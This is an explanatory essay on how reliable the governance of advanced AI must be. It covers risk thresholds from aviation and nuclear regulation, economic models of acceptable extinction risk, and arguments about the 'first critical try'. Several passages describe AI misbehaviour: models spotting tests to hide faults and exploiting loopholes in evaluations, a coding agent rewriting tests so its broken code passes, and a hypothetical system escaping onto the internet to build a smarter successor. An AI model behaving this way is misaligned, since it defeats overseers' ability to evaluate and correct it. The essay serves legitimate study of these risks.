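# How robust the governance of advanced AI must be, and whether human institutions can make it so

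## The argument and its terms

The governance of advanced AI consists of the norms, laws, company policies and institutions that shape how people research, build, release and use the most capable AI systems. The literature review *Advanced AI governance* includes future systems in the subject as well as existing ones, and much of the worry concerns systems that nobody has built yet. Some people in the field argue that this governance must almost never fail, because advanced AI could do harm so large and permanent that there would be no second chance. They also argue that the governments, companies and international bodies that would have to prevent this harm fall far short of that standard.

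Advanced AI means today's most capable AI systems and any future systems that match or exceed them. A familiar example is a coding agent, a program that takes a request in plain English, writes the software, runs it and corrects the errors. Transformative AI is a narrower term for AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. AI that did most of a country's bookkeeping, legal drafting and engineering would probably qualify, while a program that halved a bookkeeper's workday would not.

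The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), prepared with the help of over 100 experts, described the state of the technology in February 2026. Leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions. Coding agents could reliably finish some tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. At that rate, the half-hour figure is probably well out of date by October. The same systems still miscounted objects in pictures and had trouble recovering from basic errors in long tasks. Several companies had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

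### The premises

In its barest form the argument has five steps:

1. A failure in the governance of advanced AI could be catastrophic.
2. Such a failure could also be unrecoverable, meaning that humanity could not correct the mistake afterwards. Extinction and a permanent loss of control over AI systems are the usual examples.
3. Governance must therefore fail very rarely.
4. Existing institutions fail more often than that.
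5. Something must therefore change.

The argument predates advanced AI. In 1972, Alvin Weinberg, the physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, applied a version of it to nuclear power in the journal *Science*. He wrote that almost limitless energy requires constant vigilance and social institutions of unheard-of permanence, and he repeated the passage in a sequel, translated into Japanese as *社会制度と原子力(その2)* (Weinberg, 1996). The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized the argument. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Its list of such risks includes badly programmed superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks). Bostrom concluded that trial and error is unworkable for existential risks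 because there is no opportunity to learn from the error, and that people cannot necessarily rely on institutions that grew out of their experience with car accidents, epidemics and conventional wars.

Later writers filled in particular steps. Luke Muehlhauser asked in 2013 whether the world's elites would handle the arrival of AI well. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued that researchers must get alignment right on the "first critical try". Alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares listed conditions that would all have to hold for the outcome to be good.

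The argument applies even if alignment proves solvable. Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, points out that even if researchers knew how to control a superintelligence, the world would still lack political institutions able to stop a person, a company or a government from abusing it. *Avoiding perpetual risk from TAI*, a post on the Alignment Forum, also argues that lasting safety depends on whichever institutions end up controlling transformative AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research group Forethought, adds that if AI speeds up research enough, new weapons and new legal questions could arrive far faster than human institutions are designed to handle.

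### Which steps are facts and which are inferences

Three of the steps are empirical claims: that a failure could be catastrophic, that it could be unrecoverable, and that institutions fail too often. The other two are inferences, and each needs a premise that the list leaves out.

Humanity may be able to recover from a catastrophe, so evidence that AI could cause one does not by itself show that the damage would be permanent. Bostrom classed a world war fought with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade, as "endurable" because humanity could eventually recover, however horrible the events. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) applies this distinction to AI. A civilisation-scale catastrophe requires a mechanism powerful enough to cause it and safeguards too weak to stop it. A permanent outcome requires more, because several barriers may still hold. A badly aligned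 system's permissions may confine it, a developer may never release a dangerous capability, responders may contain a serious failure, and enough people, knowledge and infrastructure may remain to rebuild even after a widespread disaster.

Nobody can check the claim of unrecoverability against past cases, since there are none. Bostrom answered that risk depends on what people know at the time. Before the first atomic test, some worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but he still counts the test as an existential risk, because the knowledge of the day left some probability open. That is a reasonable way to make decisions, but it leaves the second premise resting on judgements about mechanisms, and competent people can differ widely about those. The premises also fit gradual change badly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that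 people might lose power slowly and permanently, with no single catastrophe to count as the failure.

The claim about institutions is the easiest to check once its terms are defined. An institution is a lasting organisation or set of rules that makes and enforces decisions, such as a regulator, a company board or a treaty body. Institutional capacity is the knowledge, authority, staff, speed and independence that an institution needs to do its task. An institution can have one of these and still fail because it lacks another. A city's restaurant inspectorate may have full legal power to close dirty kitchens but fail to protect diners if it has only two inspectors for four thousand restaurants, or if the mayor stops it from closing his brother's restaurant. For AI, knowledge may be the scarcest of these. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) assesses current AI governance along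 six dimensions and treats all of them as dependent on whether overseers can independently evaluate the systems they oversee.

One anonymous panellist in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, described governance failure as a direct cause of other harms, above all racing between developers and unsafe deployment. Another comment in the study was that many developers depend on a few large cloud companies, through which a breakdown in governance could spread to several AI ecosystems at once.

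The step from high stakes to a very strict standard is the weaker of the two inferences as it stands. A patient with a burst appendix, for example, will accept a risk of death under anaesthetic that would be absurd for the removal of a harmless mole. The worst outcome of surgery is the same in both cases, but not operating is far more dangerous for the patient with the burst appendix.

A little algebra shows what is missing. Let *p* be the chance of an unrecoverable failure if development goes ahead, and *q* the chance of an equally final disaster from other causes if it does not. Let *L* be the loss and *B* the benefit of going ahead. On a plain weighing of costs and benefits, going ahead is worthwhile only if

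(*p* − *q*) × *L* < *B*, or equivalently *p* − *q* < *B*/*L*.

A larger loss lowers the tolerable extra risk, as the argument requires. But we can't derive a standard from *L* without also knowing *B* and *q*. Some people reject this weighing and hold that no benefit can justify a risk of extinction. They still have to compare *p* with *q*, and if AI would prevent more final disasters than it caused, their principle would favour building it.

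In *Approaches to Acceptable Risk*, a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980) concluded that decisions about acceptable risk are choices between alternatives, so "there is no single all-purpose number" that expresses what a society will accept. They also thought that no method of choosing could be free of values. Fischhoff (1994), in *Acceptable Risk*, added that nobody should decide whether a risk is acceptable without considering the views of everyone exposed to it. For a danger to the whole species, that would mean consulting all of humanity, which no existing body comes close to doing.

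A strict standard may still be justified. If the loss is the whole human future, *B*/*L* may well be tiny. But the strictness then comes from a view about values and alternatives, which supporters of the standard have to state and defend.

### Three meanings of robustness

Fischhoff and colleagues also observed that how people define a problem often controls the decision, and much AI policy now relies on the word "robust". Writers use it for at least three properties. One is a low probability of failure, as with a lift cable. Another is acceptable performance across many possible futures, including ones the designers thought unlikely. A third is resistance to someone trying to defeat the rules.

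In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) works mainly with the second. For him, policies and institutions are robust if they keep functioning when their assumptions fail, signals are ambiguous or conditions shift unexpectedly. He contrasts robust decision making with "predict-then-act", in which planners agree on a forecast and choose the best policy for it. Predict-then-act leads to gridlock if planners cannot agree and to overconfidence if they agree on the wrong forecast. In robust decision making, analysts run each candidate policy through hundreds of plausible futures, look for the conditions in which it fails, and prefer policies that do tolerably well in most of those futures.

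A limit on training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, shows how the three can differ. Suppose a law requires a licence to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Suppose also that dangerous abilities appear only above that threshold, that very few companies can afford such a run, and that all of them obey the law. An analyst might then put the chance of an unlicensed dangerous model at one in a thousand per year, and the rule would pass the probability test.

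A limit on training compute can also become outdated. Bengio and colleagues reported that gains in capability increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after initial training, including letting a model use more computing power while it works out an answer. A model that stays under the limit could therefore become dangerous through later refinement. Better methods would also weaken the limit. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, a run that now takes 4 × 10²⁶ operations would fit under the limit after two years. US export controls had a similar problem in the 1990s. They initially defined a "high-performance computer" by a threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second, and officials had to update it six times within a decade as ordinary machines overtook it. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* cites the episode as a case of "governance misspecification",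 in which a legal term stops tracking what lawmakers cared about.

Officials could repair that weakness by revising the limit each year and counting computation used after training too, but the rule might still fail against a determined opponent. If the regulator relies on companies' own reports, a company can under-report, divide one large run among subsidiaries, or move it to a country without the law. Conversely, tamper-proof meters on every chip might make the original limit very hard to evade, but they would not correct the limit itself.

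With AI, the opponent may be the system being regulated. Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. A rule that depends on test results therefore needs to hold up even when the system being tested behaves in these ways.

In principle, all this can be expressed as a single probability. If there is a 10% chance that the assumptions behind the one-in-a-thousand estimate are wrong, and a 30% chance of failure in that case, the total chance of failure is about 3% (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.3), some thirty times the original estimate. This calculation is a useful warning about any very small probability that rests on one model of the world. But nobody has agreed probabilities for the alternative futures, and an opponent's choice of attack depends on the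 rule itself, so the failure rate in calm years is a poor guide to what happens when evasion becomes worth the trouble. Each of the three tests can catch a weakness that the others miss.

Resilience, unlike robustness, is the ability to absorb a failure, limit the harm and recover. A dyke is robust if it holds in a storm, whereas a town with pumps, boats and high ground is resilient even if its dyke fails. The compute limit has no resilience because it includes no plan for what to do after a dangerous model gets out. Writers do not always separate the two concepts. Much of what Mengesha calls a robustness gap is a lack of capacity to coordinate a response once prevention has failed, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* uses "institutional resilience" for arrangements that degrade gracefully under stress, with backups and no single point of failure.

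The chance of an unrecoverable outcome is the chance of a serious failure multiplied by the chance that nobody contains it. If prevention fails one time in a hundred and containment then fails one time in a hundred, the outcome is unrecoverable one time in ten thousand, provided that whatever causes prevention to fail does not also disable containment. Mengesha doubts that even 99% reliable prevention would guarantee containment in a complex system, and he thinks that without resilience, prevention is the only strategy available and is not enough. He says prevention is still the main consideration for existential risks. Resilience can help only while a failure is still small enough to survive, since there is no recovery from extinction.

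### From weak institutions to a remedy

Even if the first four steps all hold, the conclusion that "something must change" leaves nearly everything open. The proposed changes fall into three broad kinds. Some writers, including Mengesha, would prepare for failures that prevention misses. Others would halt development or centralise it in one closely guarded project; MIRI believes that human extinction is the default outcome unless governments intervene to stop the technology. A third group would strengthen institutions until they could govern advanced AI, with better knowledge, more staff, clearer authority and faster decisions.

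Weak institutions are a problem for each of these proposals. A halt would need inspections, controls on chips and agreement between rival states, perhaps for decades, and the institutions whose failures motivated the halt would have to do much of that work. A central project would leave fewer sites to guard, but it would concentrate the power that Bengio wants no single government or company to be able to abuse. Preparation requires competitors to plan together, and Mengesha himself expects them to do too little of it, since everyone shares the benefits while whoever slows down bears the burden. Reform takes time, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives reasons to think there may not be much.

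So the choice depends on which of these tasks imperfect institutions could manage best, with what drawbacks, and compared with what would happen if they did nothing new. MIRI's case for a halt rests both on the poor quality of institutions and on a claim about the technology, that extinction is the default outcome. Someone who had an equally low opinion of regulators but considered extinction far less likely could reasonably choose another remedy.

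## How small the chance of failure would have to be

Suppose the chance of an unrecoverable failure is *r* in any one year. The chance of getting through that year is 1 − *r*, and the chance of getting through *n* such years is 1 − *r* multiplied by itself *n* times. Whatever remains is the chance of at least one failure:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

A 1% chance of failure each year means about a 63% chance of at least one failure over a century, and a 0.1% annual chance means about 9.5%. Keeping the chance over a century to 1% would require an annual chance of no more than about 1 in 10,000. If ten developers shared that limit equally, each would be allowed about 1 in 100,000 a year.

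The 1% target is only an illustration, and many people would think it far too lax. With eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction means an expected loss of 80 million lives. Even if the allowed risk is split equally, a single developer could also push the total far over the limit. If nine developers kept to 1 in 100,000 a year and the tenth ran a risk of 1%, the combined risk would be just over 1% a year, about a hundred times the total allowed for all ten.

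The formula assumes that the risk is the same every year. If the danger lasts only a decade, perhaps because researchers then solve alignment, a risk of 1% a year adds up to a little under 10%, and keeping the total to 1% means keeping the yearly risk to about 1 in 1,000. A risk that starts at 1% and shrinks by a tenth each year never adds up to more than about 9.5%, however long the period. But any constant risk makes failure almost certain if it lasts long enough. So people who expect a short dangerous period can tolerate a much higher yearly risk than people who expect a permanent one, even if both accept the same total risk.

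The formula also assumes that each year's outcome is independent of the others. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the yearly risk is zero and that it is 2%. The average is 1%, but the century's total is about 43%, because there is an even chance that no danger ever existed. Similarly, if ten developers all relied on the same flawed method and would all fail together, the chance of at least one failure would be no higher than for a single developer. (Dependence does the opposite to layers of safeguards, where harm requires all of them to fail at once.)

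### Airliners and reactors

Regulators of other dangerous technologies have already had to choose numbers. In *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), a circular for aircraft designers, the US Federal Aviation Administration called for catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable". Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) report in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that any failure preventing continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. The European wording, according to the aviation training firm Sassofia (2024), describes a failure that nobody expects during the entire operational life of all aeroplanes of one type.

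According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the overall objective is for aircraft systems to cause less than one accident per 10 million hours. Designers assume that a typical large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, so they allow each one a hundredth of that rate, or less than one accident per billion hours.

The result covers only one failure condition for one hour, so it is less strict than it sounds. An aircraft that met that standard and flew round the clock would have a yearly risk of about 1 in 114,000 from each condition, and about 1 in 1,100 from all hundred conditions together. The allowance for one of ten AI developers, 1 in 100,000 a year, is therefore close to what designers must achieve for one catastrophic failure condition in an airliner.

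The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) based its standard on the danger to people living near a reactor. In its 1986 policy statement, it held that accidents at a plant should add no more than 0.1% to an average neighbour's risk of sudden accidental death, and that the plant's operation should add no more than 0.1% to the local population's risk of dying of cancer. It also held that the risks to society should be comparable to or less than those of competing ways to generate electricity. The standard therefore partly compares alternatives, which is how Fischhoff and colleagues had advised the NRC to judge acceptable risk.

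The better-known limit, a 1 in 10,000 chance per reactor-year of an accident that damages the core, came afterwards. According to the NRC staff paper *Elevation of the Core Damage Frequency Objective* (1997), one commissioner implied the figure in separate comments on the 1986 statement, an advisory committee proposed it in 1987, and the Commission approved it in 1990 as a benchmark subsidiary to the health objectives. The staff also tried to write a limit of one in a million for large releases of radioactive material, but gave up in 1993 because they could not define such a release without making the guideline much stricter than the health objectives.

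By 1997 the staff's concerns about the goals included the lack of one for contaminated land, although Chernobyl had shown how much that could matter to a society. Yearly averages could also hide short periods of much higher risk, such as some temporary states of a reactor. A yearly limit for AI would have the same weakness if most of the danger fell in the few weeks around a new model's release.

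The core damage limit equals the AI allowance of 1 in 10,000 a year, but it allows far more failures because it applies to each reactor separately. A fleet of 100 reactors that only just met the limit would have about a 63% chance of at least one damaged core within a century. A country can accept that risk because the containment building may hold, and because people can recover even from a large release of radiation.

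Koessler and colleagues report that the UK's nuclear regulator considers a member of the public's risk of death unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between two such limits, many industries require operators to keep reducing the risk until the cost would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. Extinction kills everyone, so a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of it gives each person a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of dying that way. The AI allowance is therefore at the limit of what the regulator would tolerate for a member of the public.

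Regulators also limit the yearly chance of accidents that kill many people at once. For an accident with 1,000 deaths, the limit ranges from 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. If the permitted chance fell in proportion to the number of deaths, even the loosest of those limits would allow only about a 1 in 8 trillion yearly chance of losing eight billion people. Precedent could therefore justify almost any limit between that and 1 in 10,000.

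### Thresholds for AI

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has argued that AI developers, like the builders of nuclear plants, should have to satisfy a regulator that the risk is low enough before they switch anything on. A risk threshold would turn that idea into a rule by setting the probability of a given harm above which the activity has to stop.

Koessler and colleagues distinguish risk thresholds from compute thresholds and capability thresholds, two substitutes that are easier to measure. A capability threshold describes something a model can do, such as give useful instructions for acquiring a biological weapon. They argue that risk is the right thing to limit in principle, since a capable model may do little harm if malicious people cannot access it or if society has strengthened its defences. But they advise companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds for now,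 because risk estimates are so unreliable.

They would still use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. A developer would decide how much extra risk of a biological attack is tolerable. It would then trace the steps from a model's abilities to an attack, and work out the level of ability at which the risk would exceed that limit without added safeguards. Setting the limit before estimating the risk makes it harder for a company to decide afterward that the estimate is acceptable. Risk thresholds also put cyberattacks and biological weapons on the same scale.

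They do not propose a number, and much about what it would have to cover is still open. A limit on a single type of disaster should be stricter than a limit on all of them. US rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast, and when regulators merged them, they set the combined limit at 100 in a million. The time period also matters, because a twelve-month limit could miss a weapon that takes several years to build.

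Choosing the baseline may be even harder. Holding a developer responsible only for the risk its model adds seems fair. But if the baseline includes the models that competitors will probably release, each company's contribution looks small, and every company can use the others' models to justify behaving recklessly.

As of June 2024, Koessler and colleagues found no frontier developer with a clear limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published capability thresholds. Google had also promised in 2018 to proceed only where benefits "substantially outweigh" risks, which could count as a very vague risk threshold. At the 2024 Seoul summit, sixteen companies agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, but they could still define those thresholds by capability. The EU's AI Act classifies general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations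 as posing systemic risk. Under the Act, measures should be proportionate to the severity and probability of harm, but it doesn't specify what probability is too high.

They consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set the limit. Most regulators in other industries appear to have copied their limits from another industry or country, and few have systematically weighed the costs and benefits. AI regulators may need to do so, because perhaps no other industry offers comparable benefits.

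### The economic case for accepting more risk

The economist Charles Jones attempted such a weighing in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). In the paper's simpler model, a society can run a powerful AI for as many years as it likes. Each year of use raises consumption per person at a rate *g* and carries a chance *δ* of ending the human race. The chance of surviving *T* years is e^(−*δT*), the continuous form of the survival formula above.

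The answer depends on how much people value extra consumption once they are already rich. Jones uses a standard utility function,

*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*^(1−*γ*)/(1−*γ*),

which becomes *ū* + log *c* when *γ* = 1. Here *c* is consumption, and *γ*, the coefficient of risk aversion, measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. The constant *ū* makes being alive better than being dead, which counts as zero. When *γ* is above 1, utility can never exceed *ū*, however rich people become.

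Society should keep the AI running as long as *δ* × *v* is no greater than *g*, where *δ* is the yearly risk of extinction, *v* is the value of a year of life divided by average yearly consumption, and *g* is the yearly growth rate. In the United States *v* is about 6, since a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000. If growth is 10% a year and the extinction risk is 1% a year, the AI should run until *v* reaches 10.

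If *γ* = 1, the value of life rises so slowly that people should stop only after consumption has grown 55-fold. That takes 40 years and carries a total extinction risk of about one in three. If *γ* = 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and the total risk has reached 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should never start, even when *γ* = 1. Jones calls the two risk figures "completely made up", so the example can show only how sensitive the answer is to the assumptions.

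In his richer model, he avoids that guess by working out the highest one-off risk of extinction worth accepting. He compares growth of 10% a year with an economic "singularity", an immediate jump to infinite consumption. He also considers AI halving the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years in the model. The table gives the highest acceptable risk in each case.

| Risk aversion (*γ*) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, deaths halved | Infinite consumption, deaths halved |
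|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

The row for *γ* = 2 can be reconstructed from total welfare, which under the model's assumptions is 325 units without AI and about 342 with 10% growth. The gamble is worthwhile if 342 times the chance of survival is more than 325, so the chance of extinction has to be below about 5%. Infinite consumption would raise the 342 only to 350, because people already made rich by 10% growth gain very little from consuming more. Halving the death rate as well as having 10% growth would raise the 342 to 458, because longer lives give everyone more years of utility, without the same diminishing returns.

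So ordinary economic assumptions do not by themselves support a big gamble. With *γ* at 2 or 3, a 10% risk of extinction is too high even for infinite wealth. The limits above 25% depend on AI making people live much longer. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also concludes that a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity, and warns that it would be rational for selfish actors who value their own survival to accept more.

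Longer life is also at the centre of Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Bostrom, whose 2002 paper had warned against trial and error with existential risks, here considers only the interests of people already alive. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average. With superintelligence, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it lengthens the average life when

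(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would still be 33%. Bostrom rejects the comparison of AI development with Russian roulette. He prefers a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation, and he notes that 170,000 people a day die as things stand.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* then lets the launch wait while safety research lowers the risk. In its tables, if the initial risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months. If the risk starts at 50%, the best delay is over nine years. The results depend heavily on how much people value the distant future. With a 50% risk and no progress on safety, the best choice in the model is to launch immediately if all years count equally, but never to launch if people discount future years at 3% annually.

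### Whom the calculations leave out

Bostrom says that he has set aside future generations and that his models do not imply a policy on their own. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström finds that disclaimer inadequate. He thinks Bostrom should take responsibility for publishing this analysis first and leaving future generations for later work that may come too late.

Including them can easily reverse the result. Suppose that humanity could otherwise last a million years and that every year counts equally. A ten-year delay would use up one hundred-thousandth of that future, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 1 in 100,000. Bostrom notes that his 2003 work showed that very long delays could in theory be best from this point of view.

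The complaint applies less directly to Jones, who does count people not yet born but gives less weight to later years. With *γ* above 1, the acceptable risk falls to zero as that discounting disappears, if AI does not lengthen lives. If AI does lengthen them, the acceptable risk rises instead. In one of his examples with no discounting, doubling everyone's lifespan doubles the total amount of life in the future, so a utilitarian would accept up to a 50% chance of extinction to get it.

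That example assumes that society must either take the risk now or never get the longer lives. If people could wait a century and then get them at a much lower risk, a utilitarian who does not discount the future would consider the delay a small loss. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait until the risk can fall no further, and his talk *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2025) lists a newer paper on how much to spend on reducing it. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) extended the original model to include pauses. A correction in August 2025 reported a coding error in those results, and in the corrected results a pause is best under some assumptions.

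Jones points out that his model makes no distinction between a 10% chance that everyone dies and the certain death of 10% of the population, although many people feel that the two are very different. Averaging causes a similar problem in Bostrom's simplest model. If 3% of people lived for 1,400 years and the other 97% died today, the average would be 42 years, slightly better than 40. Hardly anyone would agree to that exchange, which suggests that average lifespan leaves out something people care about even when they think only of those now alive.

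Häggström also objects that nobody has asked the people at risk. He doubts that an ordinary person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. He concedes that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. No institution has a way to obtain it. A supporter of Bostrom could answer that people who die while the world waits never consented to the wait. But a developer that launches a dangerous system adds a new risk to those people already face, and most people would want a much better justification for that than for waiting.

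### If nobody can estimate the risk

These limits are useful only if someone can estimate the risk and compare it with them. Koessler and colleagues consider the difficulty of estimating risk the main argument against risk thresholds for AI. There are few past incidents to count, so forecasters have to rely on models and expert judgement. Researchers poorly understand why AI systems fail. Companies know what their systems can do, but governments know more about who might misuse them. A strict limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates, and the uncertainty makes those estimates plausible.

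Regulators will not be able to estimate the risk from experience alone. To be 95% confident that it is below 1 in 10,000 a year, they would need about 30,000 years of operation without a failure. Confirming aviation's target of one in a billion per hour would likewise take about three billion flight hours, so engineers instead combine the failure rates of parts that they can test. Koessler and colleagues describe a similar method for biological attacks, in which separate assessors estimate how much a model adds to the risk at each stage, from the first idea to the release of the weapon. The method is less helpful for an AI system that escapes control in a way nobody has thought of.

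Disagreement among experts makes a strict limit even harder to meet. Suppose a regulator is 99% sure that a system is harmless but gives a 1% chance to the view that it carries an extinction risk of 1% a year. The average risk is then 1 in 10,000 a year, which is the entire allowance. A developer would have to persuade the regulator to give the pessimistic view almost no weight, and it is hard to see how anyone could do that today, when experts are so divided.

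A standard can, however, require evidence of safety without a point estimate. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which replaced the 1988 circular, exempts emergency exits and lighting from the usual analysis because so many different events can lead to an evacuation that nobody can determine the probabilities. The FAA instead requires particular design features or demonstrations of reliability for this equipment. It also told designers in 1988 that a single failure should not prevent a safe landing. A rule for AI could likewise require that no single stolen password or employee's mistake can release a dangerous model, or it could require a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence.

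This answers the objection only in part. People can test exits by rehearsing an evacuation, but they cannot rehearse losing control of a superintelligence. Any list of requirements also contains a judgement about how much safety is enough, even if nobody writes it down as a probability. When the evidence is poor, the outcome depends on who has to produce it. If developers must show that a system is safe, they may have to hold it back for years, which would delay any cures it might have found. If regulators must show that it is dangerous, developers can release it because regulators lack the evidence to stop them.

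## Whether governments and developers can learn from mistakes

Regulators in most industries get much of their evidence from accidents. In 1905 a boiler exploded in a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. The state soon wrote detailed rules for building and inspecting boilers, and engineers later drew on them for a national code. Nobody had to predict the explosion, but investigators had to find out what had happened, legislators had to pay attention, and inspectors had to enforce the new rules in all the other factories.

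Institutions that learn from accidents improve only after one has happened, which is tolerable when the accident destroys one factory and others can apply the lesson. If a single failure could be final, an institution would have to recognise the danger beforehand from theory and indirect evidence, and then stop people who had not yet harmed anyone. Few existing bodies have the knowledge or the authority to do that. In *Existential Risk and the Fermi Paradox*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier thinks that society's inability to act in advance becomes fatal once technology allows a small group to destroy the species, because he expects that some group eventually will.

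The case against today's institutions therefore depends heavily on whether people could correct a serious mistake with advanced AI. If they could, slow and reactive regulators might be good enough, as they eventually were for boilers. Otherwise, even an excellent reactive regulator would be the wrong sort of institution.

### The first critical try

In 2022, Yudkowsky set out the best-known argument that people could not correct such a mistake. It concerns the "first critical try", the first time anyone runs an AI so intelligent that it would kill everyone if it were misaligned. One of his examples is a system that can design self-replicating molecular machines, gets onto the internet without permission and pays somebody to mix the ingredients. Another is a system that breaks into enough computers to build something more intelligent than itself. He argues that developers can learn from weaker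 systems beforehand, but that nobody would survive to learn from a failure at this level.

He thinks people would work out which alignment ideas succeed if they had a century and unlimited retries. He also asks for much less safety than the standards for reactors and airliners demand. He would accept a powerful system with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people, because he thinks nearly all the difficulty is in getting below a near-certainty of killing everyone. If he is right, it hardly matters whether a regulator limits the risk to 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000, since developers would miss both by a huge margin.

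He also thinks there is a time limit. He expects that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to do so too. A careful company that builds only weak systems would not stop its competitors from building strong ones. So the field has to succeed at the first attempt, and fairly soon. He considers either requirement alone very dangerous by historical standards.

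*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which Yudkowsky wrote with Soares, presents the argument to general readers. Its chapter "A Cursed Problem" compares alignment with three difficult kinds of engineering, which Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, summarises in a review for the website Lawfare:

- Defects in a space probe often show up only after launch.
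- A nuclear reaction can grow faster than its operators can respond, and the margin for error may be narrow.
- Computer security has to hold in every odd case that an intelligent attacker might find. With a superintelligence, the attacker could be the very system that the safeguards are meant to contain.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that humanity cannot meet the challenge with anything like its current knowledge and skill.

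Engineers often succeed in all three fields, but they have had many attempts. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because two teams' software used different units of force, and two years later it put another orbiter around Mars. The comparisons are therefore good evidence that such problems are hard to solve at the first attempt, but much weaker evidence about how hard alignment is.

Kraus thinks that analogies can easily mislead when a technology has no clear precedent. The book's online supplement concedes that some analogies make alignment look easier, but says that nuclear weapons, unlike a superintelligence, do not copy themselves, improve themselves or outthink humanity. Kraus points out that this is also an analogy, and offers one in the opposite direction. Nuclear weapons developed from lethal explosives, he says, whereas AI has so far developed from fairly harmless chat assistants.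 That description of AI fits less well after the AI incidents of 2026.

### What tests on weaker systems can show

A claim about testing matters more than the comparisons. Developers correct a model by watching what it does and training it to do something else. They cannot do this with a model whose mistakes would kill them, so they have to learn about alignment from weaker models and assume that what worked on those will also work on a much more capable one.

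Yudkowsky gives several reasons to doubt that assumption. A more intelligent system has options that a weaker one lacked. If a chatbot cannot copy itself to another computer, for example, developers cannot tell from its good behaviour whether it would do so given the chance. A problem that developers have patched may come back at a higher level of ability. And a capable enough system may realise that its developers are testing it and behave well for that reason.

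That last possibility would make a good test result weaker evidence of safety. Suppose a developer thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A safe model always passes the test, and an unsafe one fails it 90% of the time. A single pass lowers the chance that the model is unsafe from 50% to about 9%, and three passes on independent tests lower it to about 0.1%. Now suppose a stronger unsafe model recognises most tests and fails only 5% of them. The same three passes would then lower the chance from 50% to only about 46%.

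Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which is some evidence that AI systems could hide their faults from developers. Yudkowsky guesses that about half of the alignment problems of superintelligence might first appear after systems have begun to hide their faults deliberately.

One response is to produce the later problems early, in a laboratory. Yudkowsky agrees that this would help, but only if researchers foresee all the dangerous problems, reproduce them in weaker systems, and find solutions that still work on the stronger ones. He doubts that they can do all of this.

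Paul Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, accepts that alignment has to work on the first critical try, and that nobody chose the problem because it looked solvable, as researchers in other fields often do. But he thinks Eliezer Yudkowsky often confuses the first point with the claim that researchers can learn nothing about alignment from earlier experiments and failures, which Christiano rejects. Researchers can study reward hacking, for instance, in which a system scores well without doing what its developers wanted. A coding agent that rewrites the tests so that its broken program passes does little damage and shows researchers the problem clearly.

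A surgeon's first operation is a critical try for the patient, but by then the surgeon has practised on cadavers and assisted at dozens of operations. Yudkowsky worries that practice on safe AI systems will lack the dangers of the real case, just as a cadaver does not bleed. Practice helps more the more closely it resembles the real task, and for AI that resemblance depends on how suddenly systems become dangerous.

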